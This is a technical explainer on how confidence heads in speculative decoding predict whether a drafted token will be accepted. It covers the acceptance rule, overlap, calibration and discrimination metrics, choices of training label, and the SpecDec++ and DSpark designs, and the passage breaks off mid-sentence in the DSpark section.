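# Predicting whether a drafted token will be accepted: how confidence heads are trained and calibrated in speculative decoding

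## What does it mean for a drafted token to be accepted?

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by large language models. A small, fast model (the draft model, or drafter) proposes the next few tokens. The large model whose output the user wants (the target model) checks the whole proposal at once and accepts or rejects the tokens in it. A confidence head is a small trained output on the drafter that estimates each token's chance of acceptance before the target model checks it.

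Two teams developed speculative decoding independently. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, made T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, run two to three times faster. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, made DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla run 2 to 2.5 times faster. Both papers define acceptance exactly. Whether a drafted token is accepted is usually a matter of chance, with a probability that depends on how the draft model's probability for that token compares with the target model's.

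### Why checking is cheap

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Each run of a language model, called a forward pass, uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries in current models. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The serving software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A 500-token answer takes 500 passes, one after another, because each pass needs the token drawn after the previous one.

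Most of the time in such a pass goes to moving data. The chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with them for a single token. Chen and colleagues split the time into three parts and argued that none grows much when a pass scores a handful of tokens instead of one. The matrix multiplications are limited by the time it takes to read the parameters in either case. The attention layers, which use information from earlier text, spend their time reading a stored cache of that text, and the cache is the same size however many new tokens there are. Large models also run across many chips, and for small messages the communication delay between chips is mostly a fixed amount per message.

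Given four drafted tokens, the target model can compute its own distribution after each of them in one pass, which takes about as long as generating one token. Chinchilla took 14.1 milliseconds per token, and the 4-billion-parameter drafter that Chen and colleagues trained for it took 1.8. Drafting four tokens and checking them in one pass therefore takes roughly 21 milliseconds and yields up to five tokens, while five ordinary passes take about 70. The measured averages were slower than this best case because the target model rejects some drafts. They were 7.52 milliseconds per token on a summarization task and 5.73 on a coding task.

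Checking extra drafted tokens can slow a server down. When the server is busy, the chip has no spare computing capacity, so a rejected token takes up room that another user's request could have used. Mixture-of-experts models can slow down further because they contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. Different drafted tokens may need different experts, and the chip has to load the weights of every expert that any of them needs. *Making Every Verified Token Count* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on one such model and found that the time per round rises with the number of drafted tokens. These delays are the main reason to predict which tokens will fail.

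### Draft, verify, correct

Write q for the drafter's distribution at some position and p for the target model's. One round of speculative decoding goes like this:

1. The drafter proposes a block of K tokens, and the software keeps the distribution q from which it drew each one.
2. The target model runs once over the text plus the block, which yields p at every drafted position and at one position past the end.
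3. The software goes through the block from left to right. It accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection it throws away that token and everything after it, and draws a replacement from the residual distribution: p minus q, with negative values set to zero and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. If it reaches the end without a rejection, it draws one extra token from p.

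Each round yields at least one token and at most K + 1, so speculative decoding never needs more target-model passes than ordinary decoding.

*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built at DeepSeek and Peking University, illustrates a round with letters. The text so far is A B C D, and the drafter proposes E F G H. H has a low confidence score, so the system doesn't send it to the target model to be checked. The target model accepts E and F, rejects G, and supplies its own token in G's place, so the round adds three tokens. H would have been discarded even if it had been checked, however good a guess it was, because it followed the rejected G.

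### The acceptance rule and why it is safe

Under the ratio rule, the software always accepts a token if the target model gives it at least as much probability as the drafter did. If the target model gives it less, the software accepts it with probability p(x)/q(x), which reduces its frequency to the right level. Sampling from the residual distribution then makes up the shortfall in tokens that the drafter proposed too rarely.

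A three-token vocabulary is enough to see it work.

| Token | q | p | Acceptance probability | min(p, q) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.2 | 0 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Token a comes out 0.6 × 0.833 = 0.5 of the time, as p requires, and b comes out 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.2 of the time. The drafter proposes c only 0.1 of the time, but another 0.2 of the time a drafted token is rejected and replaced with c, which brings the total for c to 0.3. Although c is the drafter's least likely token, it is the only one that is always accepted when drafted. The acceptance probability depends on the ratio of the target model's probability for a token to the drafter's, not on either probability alone.

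In general, a token x can reach the output in two ways. The drafter may propose x and the software accept it, which happens with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). Or the software may reject the drafter's proposal and draw x from the residual. The probability of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of min(p, q) over the vocabulary, which is also the number the residual was divided by to make it sum to 1. These cancel, so the second way has probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). The two probabilities add up to p(x).

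A bad drafter slows decoding but doesn't change the distribution of the output, apart from rounding error in the hardware. Chen and colleagues also checked this on benchmarks. Chinchilla solved 45.1% of a set of coding problems with ordinary decoding and 47.0% with speculative decoding, and its summarization scores were 0.112 and 0.114 respectively.

### Overlap: the same number, averaged

The acceptance probability belongs to one particular drafted token. Often the more useful quantity is its average over all the tokens that the drafter might have proposed, weighted by how often it would propose them. That average is the overlap:

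overlap = Σ q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

For any two numbers, the smaller equals half of their sum minus half of the gap between them. Both p and q sum to 1, so

overlap = 1 − ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The sum of the absolute gaps is the L1 distance between the distributions, and half of it is the total variation distance. In the example, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the total variation distance is 0.2 and the overlap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, matching the 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 in the table. The overlap is 1 only when the two distributions are identical, and 0 when no token has positive probability under both.

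Papers tend to use "acceptance rate" loosely, so it helps to check whether they mean the overlap at a position or the chance that the actual drafted token is accepted. *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a different symbol for each. The two can differ noticeably. In the example, the overlap is 0.8, while the drafted token's chance is 0.667, 0.833 or 1, depending on the token. A confidence head could sensibly learn to predict either quantity, and different builders have chosen differently.

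Leviathan and colleagues measured average overlaps mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for drafters about a hundredth of the target model's size. Even a bigram table, which guesses the next token using only the previous one, reached about 0.2 on English-to-German translation. By their formula, that gives a 1.25-fold speedup, because a table lookup takes almost no time.

### The greedy case

Many systems use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token instead of sampling. The software then accepts a drafted token if it is the target model's top choice and rejects it otherwise. Leviathan and colleagues treat this as a special case of the general rule. If p and q are each replaced by a distribution with all its probability on its top token, the ratio is always 0 or 1.

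Greedy acceptance can differ sharply from overlap. Suppose q = (0.44, 0.42, 0.14) and p = (0.42, 0.44, 0.14). The overlap is 0.98, so a drafted token would nearly always be accepted under sampling. Under greedy decoding it would always be rejected, because the two models rank the top two tokens in a different order. Conversely, q = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) overlap by only 0.5, but the drafted token always passes the greedy test.

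Greedy acceptance depends on the target model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) proves that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p is at most ε, greedy acceptance is certain whenever the margin exceeds √(2ε). This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and drafters are usually trained to reduce it. For a divergence of 0.02, the margin must exceed 0.2. Below that threshold, the draft may still be accepted, but a low divergence doesn't guarantee it. Some serving software relaxes the test and accepts tokens that come close to the top choice, which changes what the model writes.

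A prediction of "70% likely to be accepted" also means something different under greedy decoding. Under sampling, some of the uncertainty comes from the random acceptance step and would remain even if p were known. Greedy decoding removes that randomness, so the prediction is uncertain only because it is made without access to p.

### How one rejection spoils the rest

Verification keeps only the unbroken run of passing tokens from the start of the block, so a drafted token is accepted only if it and every token before it pass. *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (Fan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The conditional acceptance probability at position k is the probability that the token there passes, given that all earlier tokens passed. The prefix survival S(k) is the probability that all tokens up to and including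 position k pass, and it equals the product of the conditional probabilities up to k. This follows from the chain rule of probability and doesn't assume that the positions are independent.

If three drafted tokens have conditional acceptance probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their survival probabilities are 0.9, 0.72 and 0.504. These sum to 2.124, the expected number of drafted tokens kept per round. Adding the one token that the target model always contributes gives an expected accepted length of 3.124. Early positions affect this length more than they seem to. Raising the first conditional probability from 0.9 to 1 would add 0.236 tokens per round, slightly more than the 0.216 gained by raising the third from 0.7 to 1.

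If every position had the same acceptance chance α, a round with K drafted tokens would produce (1 − α^(K+1)) / (1 − α) tokens on average, as Leviathan and colleagues showed. With α = 0.8, the average is 3.69 tokens when five are drafted and 4.57 when ten are, and it stays below 5 however many are drafted.

In practice, the chance of acceptance varies with a token's position in the block. Cheng and colleagues measured conditional acceptance at each position on chat prompts. For Eagle3, which drafts tokens one after another, it rose from 0.53 at the first position to 0.74 deeper into the block, because text is easier to continue once its opening words have set its direction. For DFlash, which drafts the whole block in a single pass, it fell from 0.72 to 0.63. DFlash's later tokens don't depend on which earlier tokens it sampled, so it can mix "of course" and "no problem" into "of problem".

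Acceptance also depends on the subject of the text. With blocks of seven tokens and a 4-billion-parameter target model, DSpark's average accepted length was 6.11 on grade-school mathematics and 3.64 on a chat benchmark. Both figures include the target model's own token, so the average chat round kept 2.64 of the seven drafted tokens.

### What makes a good forecast of acceptance

A score that predicts acceptance can be good or bad in two separate respects, and they come apart easily.

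A predictor is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain on many days. If the forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. Likewise, about 70% of the drafted tokens scored 0.7 should be accepted. A reliability diagram plots the observed acceptance rate against the predicted score, and a perfectly calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal.

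The usual single-number summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is computed by grouping predictions into bins by score, taking the absolute gap between the average score and the observed acceptance rate in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Small differences in ECE deserve some suspicion. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on estimating ECE, notes that the binned version tends to overstate the true error and requires choosing the number of bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that measured ECE falls as the test set grows, even when the model's true calibration does not change.

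Discrimination is how well the scores rank accepted tokens above rejected ones. The common measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked accepted token scores higher than a randomly picked rejected one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Log loss responds to both. If y is 1 for an accepted token and 0 for a rejected one, and c is the score, the loss is −[y log c + (1 − y) log(1 − c)]. It is small when c is close to y and grows without limit as c approaches the wrong label. Log loss, also called binary cross-entropy, is the usual basis for training confidence heads.

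Suppose the target model accepts 100 drafted tokens and rejects another 100, and three predictors score them all:

| Scores given | AUC | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to every accepted token, 0.6 to every rejected one | 1 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 to every token | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 to every accepted token, 0.01 to every rejected one | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The scores in the top row are badly calibrated even though they rank the tokens perfectly, because they assign a 60% chance of acceptance to tokens that are never accepted. A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated here but can't distinguish tokens that will be accepted from those that will be rejected.

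A milder version of the top row occurs in real systems. *TreeSpark* (2026), which drafts branching trees of candidate tokens, tested the drafter's own probability for a token as a predictor of acceptance. This probability ranked tokens well, with an AUC of 0.883, but it averaged 0.622 while the true acceptance rate was 0.498. Similar overconfidence has long been reported in neural networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration could get worse even as classification error fell.

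Whether bad calibration hurts depends on how the system uses the scores. If it only cuts off tokens below some threshold, the top row's scores work perfectly with a threshold of 0.75. If it has to estimate how many tokens a longer block would gain, it needs the actual probabilities, and errors multiply along the block. A head that gives 0.9 at each of five positions implies a 59% chance that all five tokens are accepted. If the true probability at each position is 0.8, the real chance is 33%.

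### The confidence head and the decision it informs

Leviathan and colleagues pointed out that a fixed block length is inefficient when some stretches of text are easy to predict and others hard. They suggested predicting acceptance and varying the length to match, and estimated that perfect predictions could increase the speedup by up to about 60%. Huang, Guo and Wang (2024) explained in *SpecDec++* that drafting too many tokens wastes the drafter's work on the discarded ones, while drafting too few makes the slower target model run more often. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 drafter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 target, a drafter pass took 0.023 seconds and a target pass 0.112. They calculated that, under greedy decoding, a system that always stopped drafting just before the first mistake would run 2.92 times as fast as the target model alone, compared with 1.90 times for the best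 fixed length.

The position of the first mistake isn't available to a real system in advance, so a confidence head estimates it. At each position, the head uses the internal state that the drafter has already computed to estimate the conditional acceptance probability. The head can be very small. In DSpark it is a single weighted sum mapped to a probability, and Huang and colleagues, who call theirs an acceptance prediction head, use a small network whose overhead they could not distinguish from noise. Multiplying the scores from the start of the block estimates prefix survival.

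The computation that estimate can save depends on the drafter. A drafter that works token by token can stop early, as in SpecDec++, and skip the rest of the block. If the drafter produces the whole block in a single pass, no drafting is left to skip, and the system can only choose how much of the block to send to the target model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a current model that works this way. Its drafter proposes five tokens at a time, and a scheduler uses the head's scores and the server's load to choose how many to verify for each request.

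## What number is the head taught to predict?

Training a confidence head requires a label for every drafted token in the training data, which is the number the head's score should match. There are at least three ways to express the acceptance of a drafted token x as a number.

- The recorded outcome is 1 if the target model accepts x and 0 if it rejects it.
- The acceptance ratio is min(1, p(x)/q(x)), the probability that verification accepts this particular x.
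- The overlap is Σ min(p, q), the average of that probability over all the tokens the drafter might have proposed.

All three are in use. *PACER* (2026) trains a small layer on recorded outcomes to screen blocks of drafted tokens before the target model checks them. The drafter writes a long run of tokens, for example 50, and the software compares them with the target model's own. Tokens before the first mismatch are labeled 1, and the mismatch and everything after it are labeled 0. *Verification-Aware Training for Speculative Decoding* (Gu, Heo and colleagues, 2026) also uses labels of 0 and 1, but simulates verification at every training step.

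Huang and colleagues trained the SpecDec++ head to predict the ratio. They ran the drafter over responses that the target model had written, drew one token from q at each position, and computed the ratio for that token. For DSpark, Cheng and colleagues used the overlap as the label. The same label appears in the documentation of AngelSpec, a toolkit for training drafters, as 1 minus half the L1 distance between the two models' distributions.

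Both *PACER* and Gu and colleagues label every token after the first rejection 0, even if it would have been accepted on its own. A head trained on these labels predicts prefix survival, the probability that a token and all those before it are accepted. The ratio and the overlap describe one position at a time, so their scores have to be multiplied along the block to estimate survival. Multiplying scores that already represent survival counts early rejections repeatedly. In the earlier example with conditional acceptance probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, all three tokens pass with probability 0.504, but the product of the three survival probabilities (0.9, 0.72 and 0.504) is only 0.327. The rest of this discussion uses the per-position outcome, which Gu and colleagues also define.

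The labels also require different amounts of data and computation. The ratio requires only two probabilities per position, p(x) and q(x), while the overlap requires both distributions over the whole vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues found that sending the target model's full output between machines was a bottleneck, so they sent its last internal state instead and computed the distribution locally, only at the positions they needed. DSpark already computes the L1 distance to train its drafter, so computing the overlap takes almost no further arithmetic.

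### Each label is an average of a noisier one

For a given text so far, p and q are fixed, and the recorded outcome depends on two random draws. The drafter draws x, and the verifier then makes a draw to accept or reject it. Averaging the outcome over the verifier's draw, with x held fixed, gives the ratio. Averaging the ratio over the drafter's draw gives the overlap, as the sum in the previous section shows. Samarin and colleagues therefore interpret the overlap as the marginal probability of acceptance.

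In the three-token example from the previous section, where q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and p = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the labels are as follows.

| Label | Values, with how often each occurs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome | 1 (80%), 0 (20%) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Acceptance ratio | 0.833 (60%), 0.667 (30%), 1 (10%) | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Overlap | 0.8 (always) | 0.8 | 0 |

In this example, the recorded outcome has a variance of 0.16, of which 0.15 comes from the verifier's draw and 0.01 from the choice of token. Training on ratios instead of outcomes therefore removes nearly all the noise, and training on the overlap removes the rest.

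Estimating the mean to within a standard error of 0.01 takes 1,600 recorded outcomes or 100 ratios, while a single overlap gives it exactly. The difference is smaller in real training because the same context rarely occurs twice. The head has to generalize across similar contexts whose overlaps differ, which adds variation to all three labels alike. Averaging over the draws still loses no accuracy as long as the head has no information about them.

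### What the overlap leaves out

That condition fails if the head receives the drafted token as input. In the example, the target model accepts b two-thirds of the time and c every time, but both get the label 0.8. A head trained on overlaps would learn to ignore the drafted token, since the label doesn't depend on it.

Whether this matters depends on the head's inputs. In SpecDec++, the drafter reads the sampled token first, and the head uses the resulting internal state. It can therefore learn from ratio labels or recorded outcomes that b is riskier than c. DSpark's head receives the previous token and the drafter's internal state at the current position, but not the candidate token. It can't distinguish b from c under any label, so the overlap is the least noisy of the three labels for this head.

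Leaving out the candidate also helps keep the decision to verify a token from depending on which token it turns out to be. Cheng and colleagues note that this dependence must be avoided because it can distort the output.

The omission is a bigger problem when the drafter proposes a tree, with several alternatives at the same position. The scheduler then has to rank these alternatives, but DSpark's head gives them all the same score. *TreeSpark* tested the head on 34,216 candidate tokens from such trees and measured an AUC of 0.699. The tied scores partly explain this low AUC. The test also counted a token as accepted only if it was the target model's top choice, which isn't what the head was trained to predict.

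### Training on a probability instead of a yes or no

Binary cross-entropy, or log loss, looks as though it was made for labels of 0 and 1. It works unchanged for anything in between. The head produces a raw number z, called the logit, and converts it to a score c = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a label y, the derivative of the loss L with respect to the score is (c − y)/(c(1 − c)), and the derivative of the score with respect to the logit is c(1 − c). Multiplying them leaves

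dL/dz = c − y.

Training raises the logit when the score is below the label y and lowers it when the score is above y, in proportion to the gap. The derivation also holds when y is a fraction.

Suppose the head currently predicts 0.6 in the three-token example. An overlap label always produces a gradient of −0.2. Recorded outcomes produce −0.4 in 80% of cases and +0.6 in the other 20%. Ratios produce −0.233, −0.067 or −0.4, depending on the token. The average gradient is −0.2 for all three labels, but it varies much more from case to case with recorded outcomes.

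The loss is linear in the label y, so its average over many labels depends only on their mean. If m is the mean label among all cases with the same head inputs, the average loss is −[m log c + (1 − m) log(1 − c)], which is smallest at c = m. The best prediction is therefore the conditional mean of the label, given the head's inputs. With enough data and capacity, a head without access to the candidate should learn the same prediction under all three labels.

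The average loss at that best prediction is the entropy of m, which is zero only if m is 0 or 1. For m = 0.8 it is 0.500, using natural logarithms. On the three-token example, a perfect head that doesn't receive the candidate would therefore have a loss of 0.500 whichever label it trained on. A perfect head that also received the candidate could predict each token's ratio, which would lower the average loss by only 0.039, to 0.461. A raw training loss is hard to interpret without such a reference point, because 0.5 could be a poor result on easy text or the best possible result on hard text.

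With soft labels, part of this floor can be computed and subtracted. Huang and colleagues used the identity

KL(y‖c) = BCE(y, c) − H(y),

where H(y) is the label's own entropy and the left-hand side is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the score equals the label. On held-out prompts, the divergence was 0.412 for a head with a single linear layer and 0.383 for their deepest one. Both heads trained with equal weight on acceptances and rejections; unequal weights shift the best prediction away from the mean.

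Part of the divergence in those figures would remain with any head, because the ratio depends on p, which isn't available when the head makes its prediction. It is unknown how much of the 0.383 is unavoidable. When the labels are recorded outcomes, subtracting their entropy changes nothing, because a label of exactly 0 or 1 has zero entropy.

#### Why not squared error?

Squared error, (c − y)², also has its minimum at the conditional mean, so it is a valid alternative. Absolute error is not, because its minimum is at the median. A head trained with it on outcomes that are 1 in 80% of cases would learn to output 1 rather than 0.8. The lowest average squared error a head can reach is the variance of its label. For a head without access to the candidate, that would be 0.16, 0.01 or 0 in the example, depending on the label, so losses from heads with different labels could not be compared directly.

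The larger difference between the losses is in their gradients for confident mistakes. The gradient of squared error with respect to the logit is 2(c − y)c(1 − c), and the factor c(1 − c) is tiny when the score c is close to 0 or 1. If the head gives 0.99 to a token that the target model rejects, the gradient is 0.99 under cross-entropy but about 0.02 under squared error, so a head trained with squared error would be slow to correct its most confident errors.

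Cross-entropy also penalizes errors of the same size more heavily near 0 and 1. Predicting 0.59 when the true chance is 0.5 raises the expected loss by 0.016, while predicting 0.99 when it is 0.9 raises it by 0.144, about nine times as much. Squared error penalizes both mistakes equally. Since Huang and colleagues report that most of their labels were close to 1, a head's accuracy matters most at the upper end of the scale.

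### A different decoding rule needs a different label

The ratio and the overlap describe verification by sampling. Greedy decoding accepts a drafted token only if it is the target model's top choice. *TVP* (2026), a paper on training drafters, also makes this distinction.

Two models' distributions can overlap almost completely and still fail the greedy test every time. For example, with two tokens, p = (0.51, 0.49) and q = (0.49, 0.51) have an overlap of 0.98, but their most likely tokens differ. A head that had learned to predict the overlap perfectly would give a score of 0.98 to a token that the greedy test always rejects.

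Between these cases lies a whole range of temperatures. Temperature is a setting that divides a model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. Low values concentrate the probability on the top tokens, and greedy decoding is the limit at zero. Applying the same temperature to both models changes the overlap:

| Temperature | Two-token example | Three-token example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
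| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.785 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.994 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 1 |

In the two-token example, the overlap falls to 0 as the temperature approaches 0, because the models rank the tokens differently. In the three-token example, the overlap dips slightly and then rises to 1, because both models rank token a first. No single correction, such as scaling every score down by a tenth, could therefore convert scores for temperature 1 into scores for greedy decoding. The head would need some information about whether the two models agree on the top token.

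Under greedy decoding, the three labels are also equal. Once p and q are fixed, neither the drafter nor the verifier samples randomly, so the recorded outcome, the ratio and the overlap are either all 0 or all 1.

Other verification rules give different labels. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) describes a naive rule in which the target model samples its own token independently and the drafted token is accepted only if the two match. A drafted token x is then accepted with probability p(x), and the average acceptance rate is Σ p(x)q(x), which is 0.39 in the three-token example instead of 0.8. Even a drafter identical to the target model would often have its tokens rejected. Exact matches against the target model's text, as in *PACER*, are therefore sound labels for greedy decoding, but they would understate acceptance under the ratio rule if the target model had sampled that text.

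Sharma analyzes several looser acceptance tests that serving software can use, such as accepting any of the target model's top m tokens. A confidence head would need different training labels for each test. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) handles this problem in drafter training by defining acceptance "under the criterion in use" and writing separate losses for greedy decoding and sampling. A confidence head's labels could also be defined by the criterion in use.

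Confidence heads are sometimes used under a different decoding rule from the one they were trained for. Liu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *AdaSpark*, ran DSpark drafters under greedy decoding, although DSpark trains the head on acceptance at temperature 1. When they replaced the head's estimate with a model fitted to the target model's actual decisions, log loss fell by 10.5% to 15.0% across four target models. They suggest that the mismatch may explain part of the head's higher log loss, but it's hard to tell how much, because the fitted model also used the drafter's own probabilities and kept learning during serving.

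DSpark's head doesn't receive the temperature as an input, which is another problem for a public server if its users can choose the temperature. Given the same internal state and previous token, the head produces the same score whether a user samples at temperature 1 or decodes greedily.

### Has anyone compared the labels?

No published experiment seems to have trained the same head on recorded outcomes, ratios and overlaps in turn and compared the scores. In theory, a head that isn't given the candidate would reach the same answer with all three, probably fastest with overlaps, while a head that is given the candidate would do worse with overlaps. We can only guess how much worse it would do on real text.

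The nearest evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who compared labels for two decoding rules. Using the drafter DFlash with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 target, they simulated verification by both greedy matching and the sampling rule throughout training. Accepted lengths under the two rules were correlated at 0.92 to 0.93. They then trained drafters with each rule, on text the target had generated either greedily or at temperature 1, and tested every version under both kinds of decoding. Switching the rule changed the average accepted length by at most 0.02 tokens and the speedup over ordinary decoding by at most 0.02×.

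This is reassuring about near-ties like the two-token example, which must be rare enough in ordinary text not to change the overall pattern. But the experiment measured the drafter's speed, and the head was only a training aid whose scores the software didn't use during decoding. The correlation could also be high even if one rule consistently accepted more tokens than the other, which would matter a great deal for a scheduler that treats a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of acceptance. And both sets of labels were zeros and ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether ratios or overlaps would have trained a better head.

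## How is the head built and trained?

The choice of label doesn't determine most of the head's design, including its inputs and the text it trains on. SpecDec++ and DSpark, the two designs with the fullest published recipes, differ on nearly all of these choices. SpecDec++ adds a head to an already trained drafter and trains only the head, while DSpark trains the head and drafter together.

### SpecDec++: a head on a finished drafter

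The drafter in SpecDec++ is an ordinary language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each token it reads, its last layer produces a vector, the token's final embedding, which the model uses to compute the next-token distribution. The head reduces the same vector to a single logit, which a sigmoid turns into a score. Huang and colleagues built the head as a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. They varied the depth D from 0 to 4, with D = 0 making the head just a weighted sum.

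The training text consists of responses that the 70-billion-parameter target model wrote to 40,000 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. The labels are the acceptance ratios of tokens drawn from q along these responses, as described earlier. The inputs are harder to get because the head has to score a drafted token from the embedding that the drafter computes after reading that token, but the responses contain only the target model's tokens.

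Huang and colleagues adapted a method from BERT, an older language model trained to fill in randomly hidden words. They kept a random 15% of the target model's tokens and replaced the other 85% with tokens sampled from the drafter. One drafter pass over the resulting sequence produces an embedding for every token, but the loss includes only the drafted tokens.

However, the mixture isn't coherent text. The drafter proposed each token as a continuation of the target model's response, not of the mixture. Suppose the response begins "no problem". The drafter draws "of" at the first position and, given "no", draws "problem" at the second. The mixture can then begin "of problem". The label for "problem" is its acceptance ratio after "no", but the head must predict that ratio from an embedding computed after "of". The two models agree often, so many drafted tokens are presumably identical to the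 ones they replace, which limits the damage. Even so, Huang and colleagues warn that the mismatch with real decoding may make the head overconfident.

Training took three passes over the data, with batches of 32 and a starting learning rate of 0.00005. The reported estimate is about 1,000 GPU-hours to generate the data and about 20 to train each head.

The head can score a token only after the drafter has read it, so each score arrives one step late. The pass that reads token 3 also proposes token 4. In the published algorithm, the software draws a new token, multiplies the running survival estimate by the previous token's score, and then decides whether to stop. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and drafting should stop once the estimated risk of a rejection exceeds 0.3. The risk is 0.1 after one score, 0.28 after two and 0.496 after three, so drafting stops after the third score.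 By then the drafter has proposed a fourth token, which goes to the target model without a score.

### What extra weight on rejections does to the scores

Most drafted tokens have labels close to 1, so a head could reach a low loss while learning little about rejections. To counter this, Huang and colleagues weighted the two halves of the cross-entropy separately:

L = −w_acc · y log c − w_rej · (1 − y) log(1 − c)

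They kept w_acc at 1 and tried values of 1, 3, 6 and 12 for w_rej.

Unequal weights change the score that minimizes the loss. The derivative with respect to the logit becomes w_rej(1 − y)c − w_acc·y(1 − c). Setting it to zero gives

c/(1 − c) = (w_acc/w_rej) · y/(1 − y), or c = w_acc·y / (w_acc·y + w_rej(1 − y)).

With w_acc = 1, the weighting divides the odds of acceptance by w_rej. For example, if the true probability is 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1. Setting w_rej = 6 reduces them to 1.5 to 1, so the head learns to output 0.6. The loss is still linear in y, so if labels vary among cases with the same inputs, the formula applies to their mean.

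| True acceptance probability | w_rej = 1 | w_rej = 3 | w_rej = 6 | w_rej = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The error compounds along a block. If three tokens each have a true conditional probability of 0.9, the target model accepts 2.44 of them on average, but a head trained with w_rej = 6 would imply an average of 1.18.

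In exchange, the head becomes more sensitive to rejections at any fixed cutoff. If a system stops at the first score below 0.5, an unweighted head stops it only at tokens with less than a 50% chance of acceptance, while a head trained with w_rej = 6 stops it at tokens with less than an 86% chance. The weighted head therefore catches more tokens that would be rejected, but also gives up more that would be accepted. Raising the unweighted head's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.86 would have the same effect, so it isn't clear that the weighting helps.

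The published ablation suggests that weighting rejections more heavily gains little. Huang and colleagues tuned a threshold h, the estimated rejection risk above which drafting stops. The best h was usually 0.3 for equal weights, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for weights of 3, 6 and 12. For a block with a single scored token, these settings stop drafting when the true acceptance probability falls below 0.70, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.57, respectively. The first three are nearly the same. The fourth is lower, but matching the others would have required an h of about 0.82, and they tried no value between 0.7 and 0.9. Once they had tuned h and the depth, the best throughput at each weight differed by only about 1% on each of three test sets.

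The fit to the true probabilities got worse by about as much as the formula predicts. On held-out prompts, the divergence between labels and scores for heads with D = 3 was 0.384 with equal weights and rose to 0.454, 0.582 and 0.781 with unequal weights, increases of 0.07, 0.20 and 0.40. For a token with a true probability of 0.9, the increases for a perfectly trained head would be 0.07, 0.23 and 0.49. Most of the apparent loss of accuracy is therefore probably distortion introduced by the weights rather than a failure to learn.

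If a head has reached its optimum, the distortion from the loss weights can be reversed. With w_acc = 1, the true acceptance probability is w_rej·c / (w_rej·c + 1 − c), where c is the head's output. SpecDec++ doesn't apply this correction, since tuning the stopping threshold h largely compensates for the distortion. Tuning h can't compensate fully, because the weighting can change how blocks rank. For example, two tokens with true acceptance probabilities of 0.9 each are more likely to both be accepted than a pair at 0.99 and 0.81 (0.810 against 0.802). With w_rej = 6, the head's scores multiply to 0.36 for the first pair and 0.39 for the second, which reverses the order.

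### DSpark: a head trained with its drafter

DSpark drafts in two stages. First, a network taken from DFlash processes the whole block in one pass and produces an internal state h_k and raw scores for every possible token at each position k. Then a lightweight serial stage, the Markov head, chooses the tokens from left to right. It looks up 256 numbers for the token it has just chosen and converts them into adjustments to the next position's scores. For example, choosing "of" raises the score for "course" and lowers the score for "problem".

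The confidence head reuses both ingredients:

c_k = σ(w · [h_k ; e(x_{k−1})])

Here e(x_{k−1}) is the 256-number entry for the previous token, the brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, w is a vector of trained weights and σ is the sigmoid. The head has no hidden layer. At the first position, the previous token is the anchor, which is the last token the target model supplied.

In principle these inputs determine q completely, because the drafter computes q from the same two vectors. But a single weighted sum can extract only part of that information. For instance, it can't compute exactly how much probability q gives to its top token.

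Cheng and colleagues freeze the target model, along with the embedding table and output layer that the drafter borrows from it. They train everything else on three losses at once:

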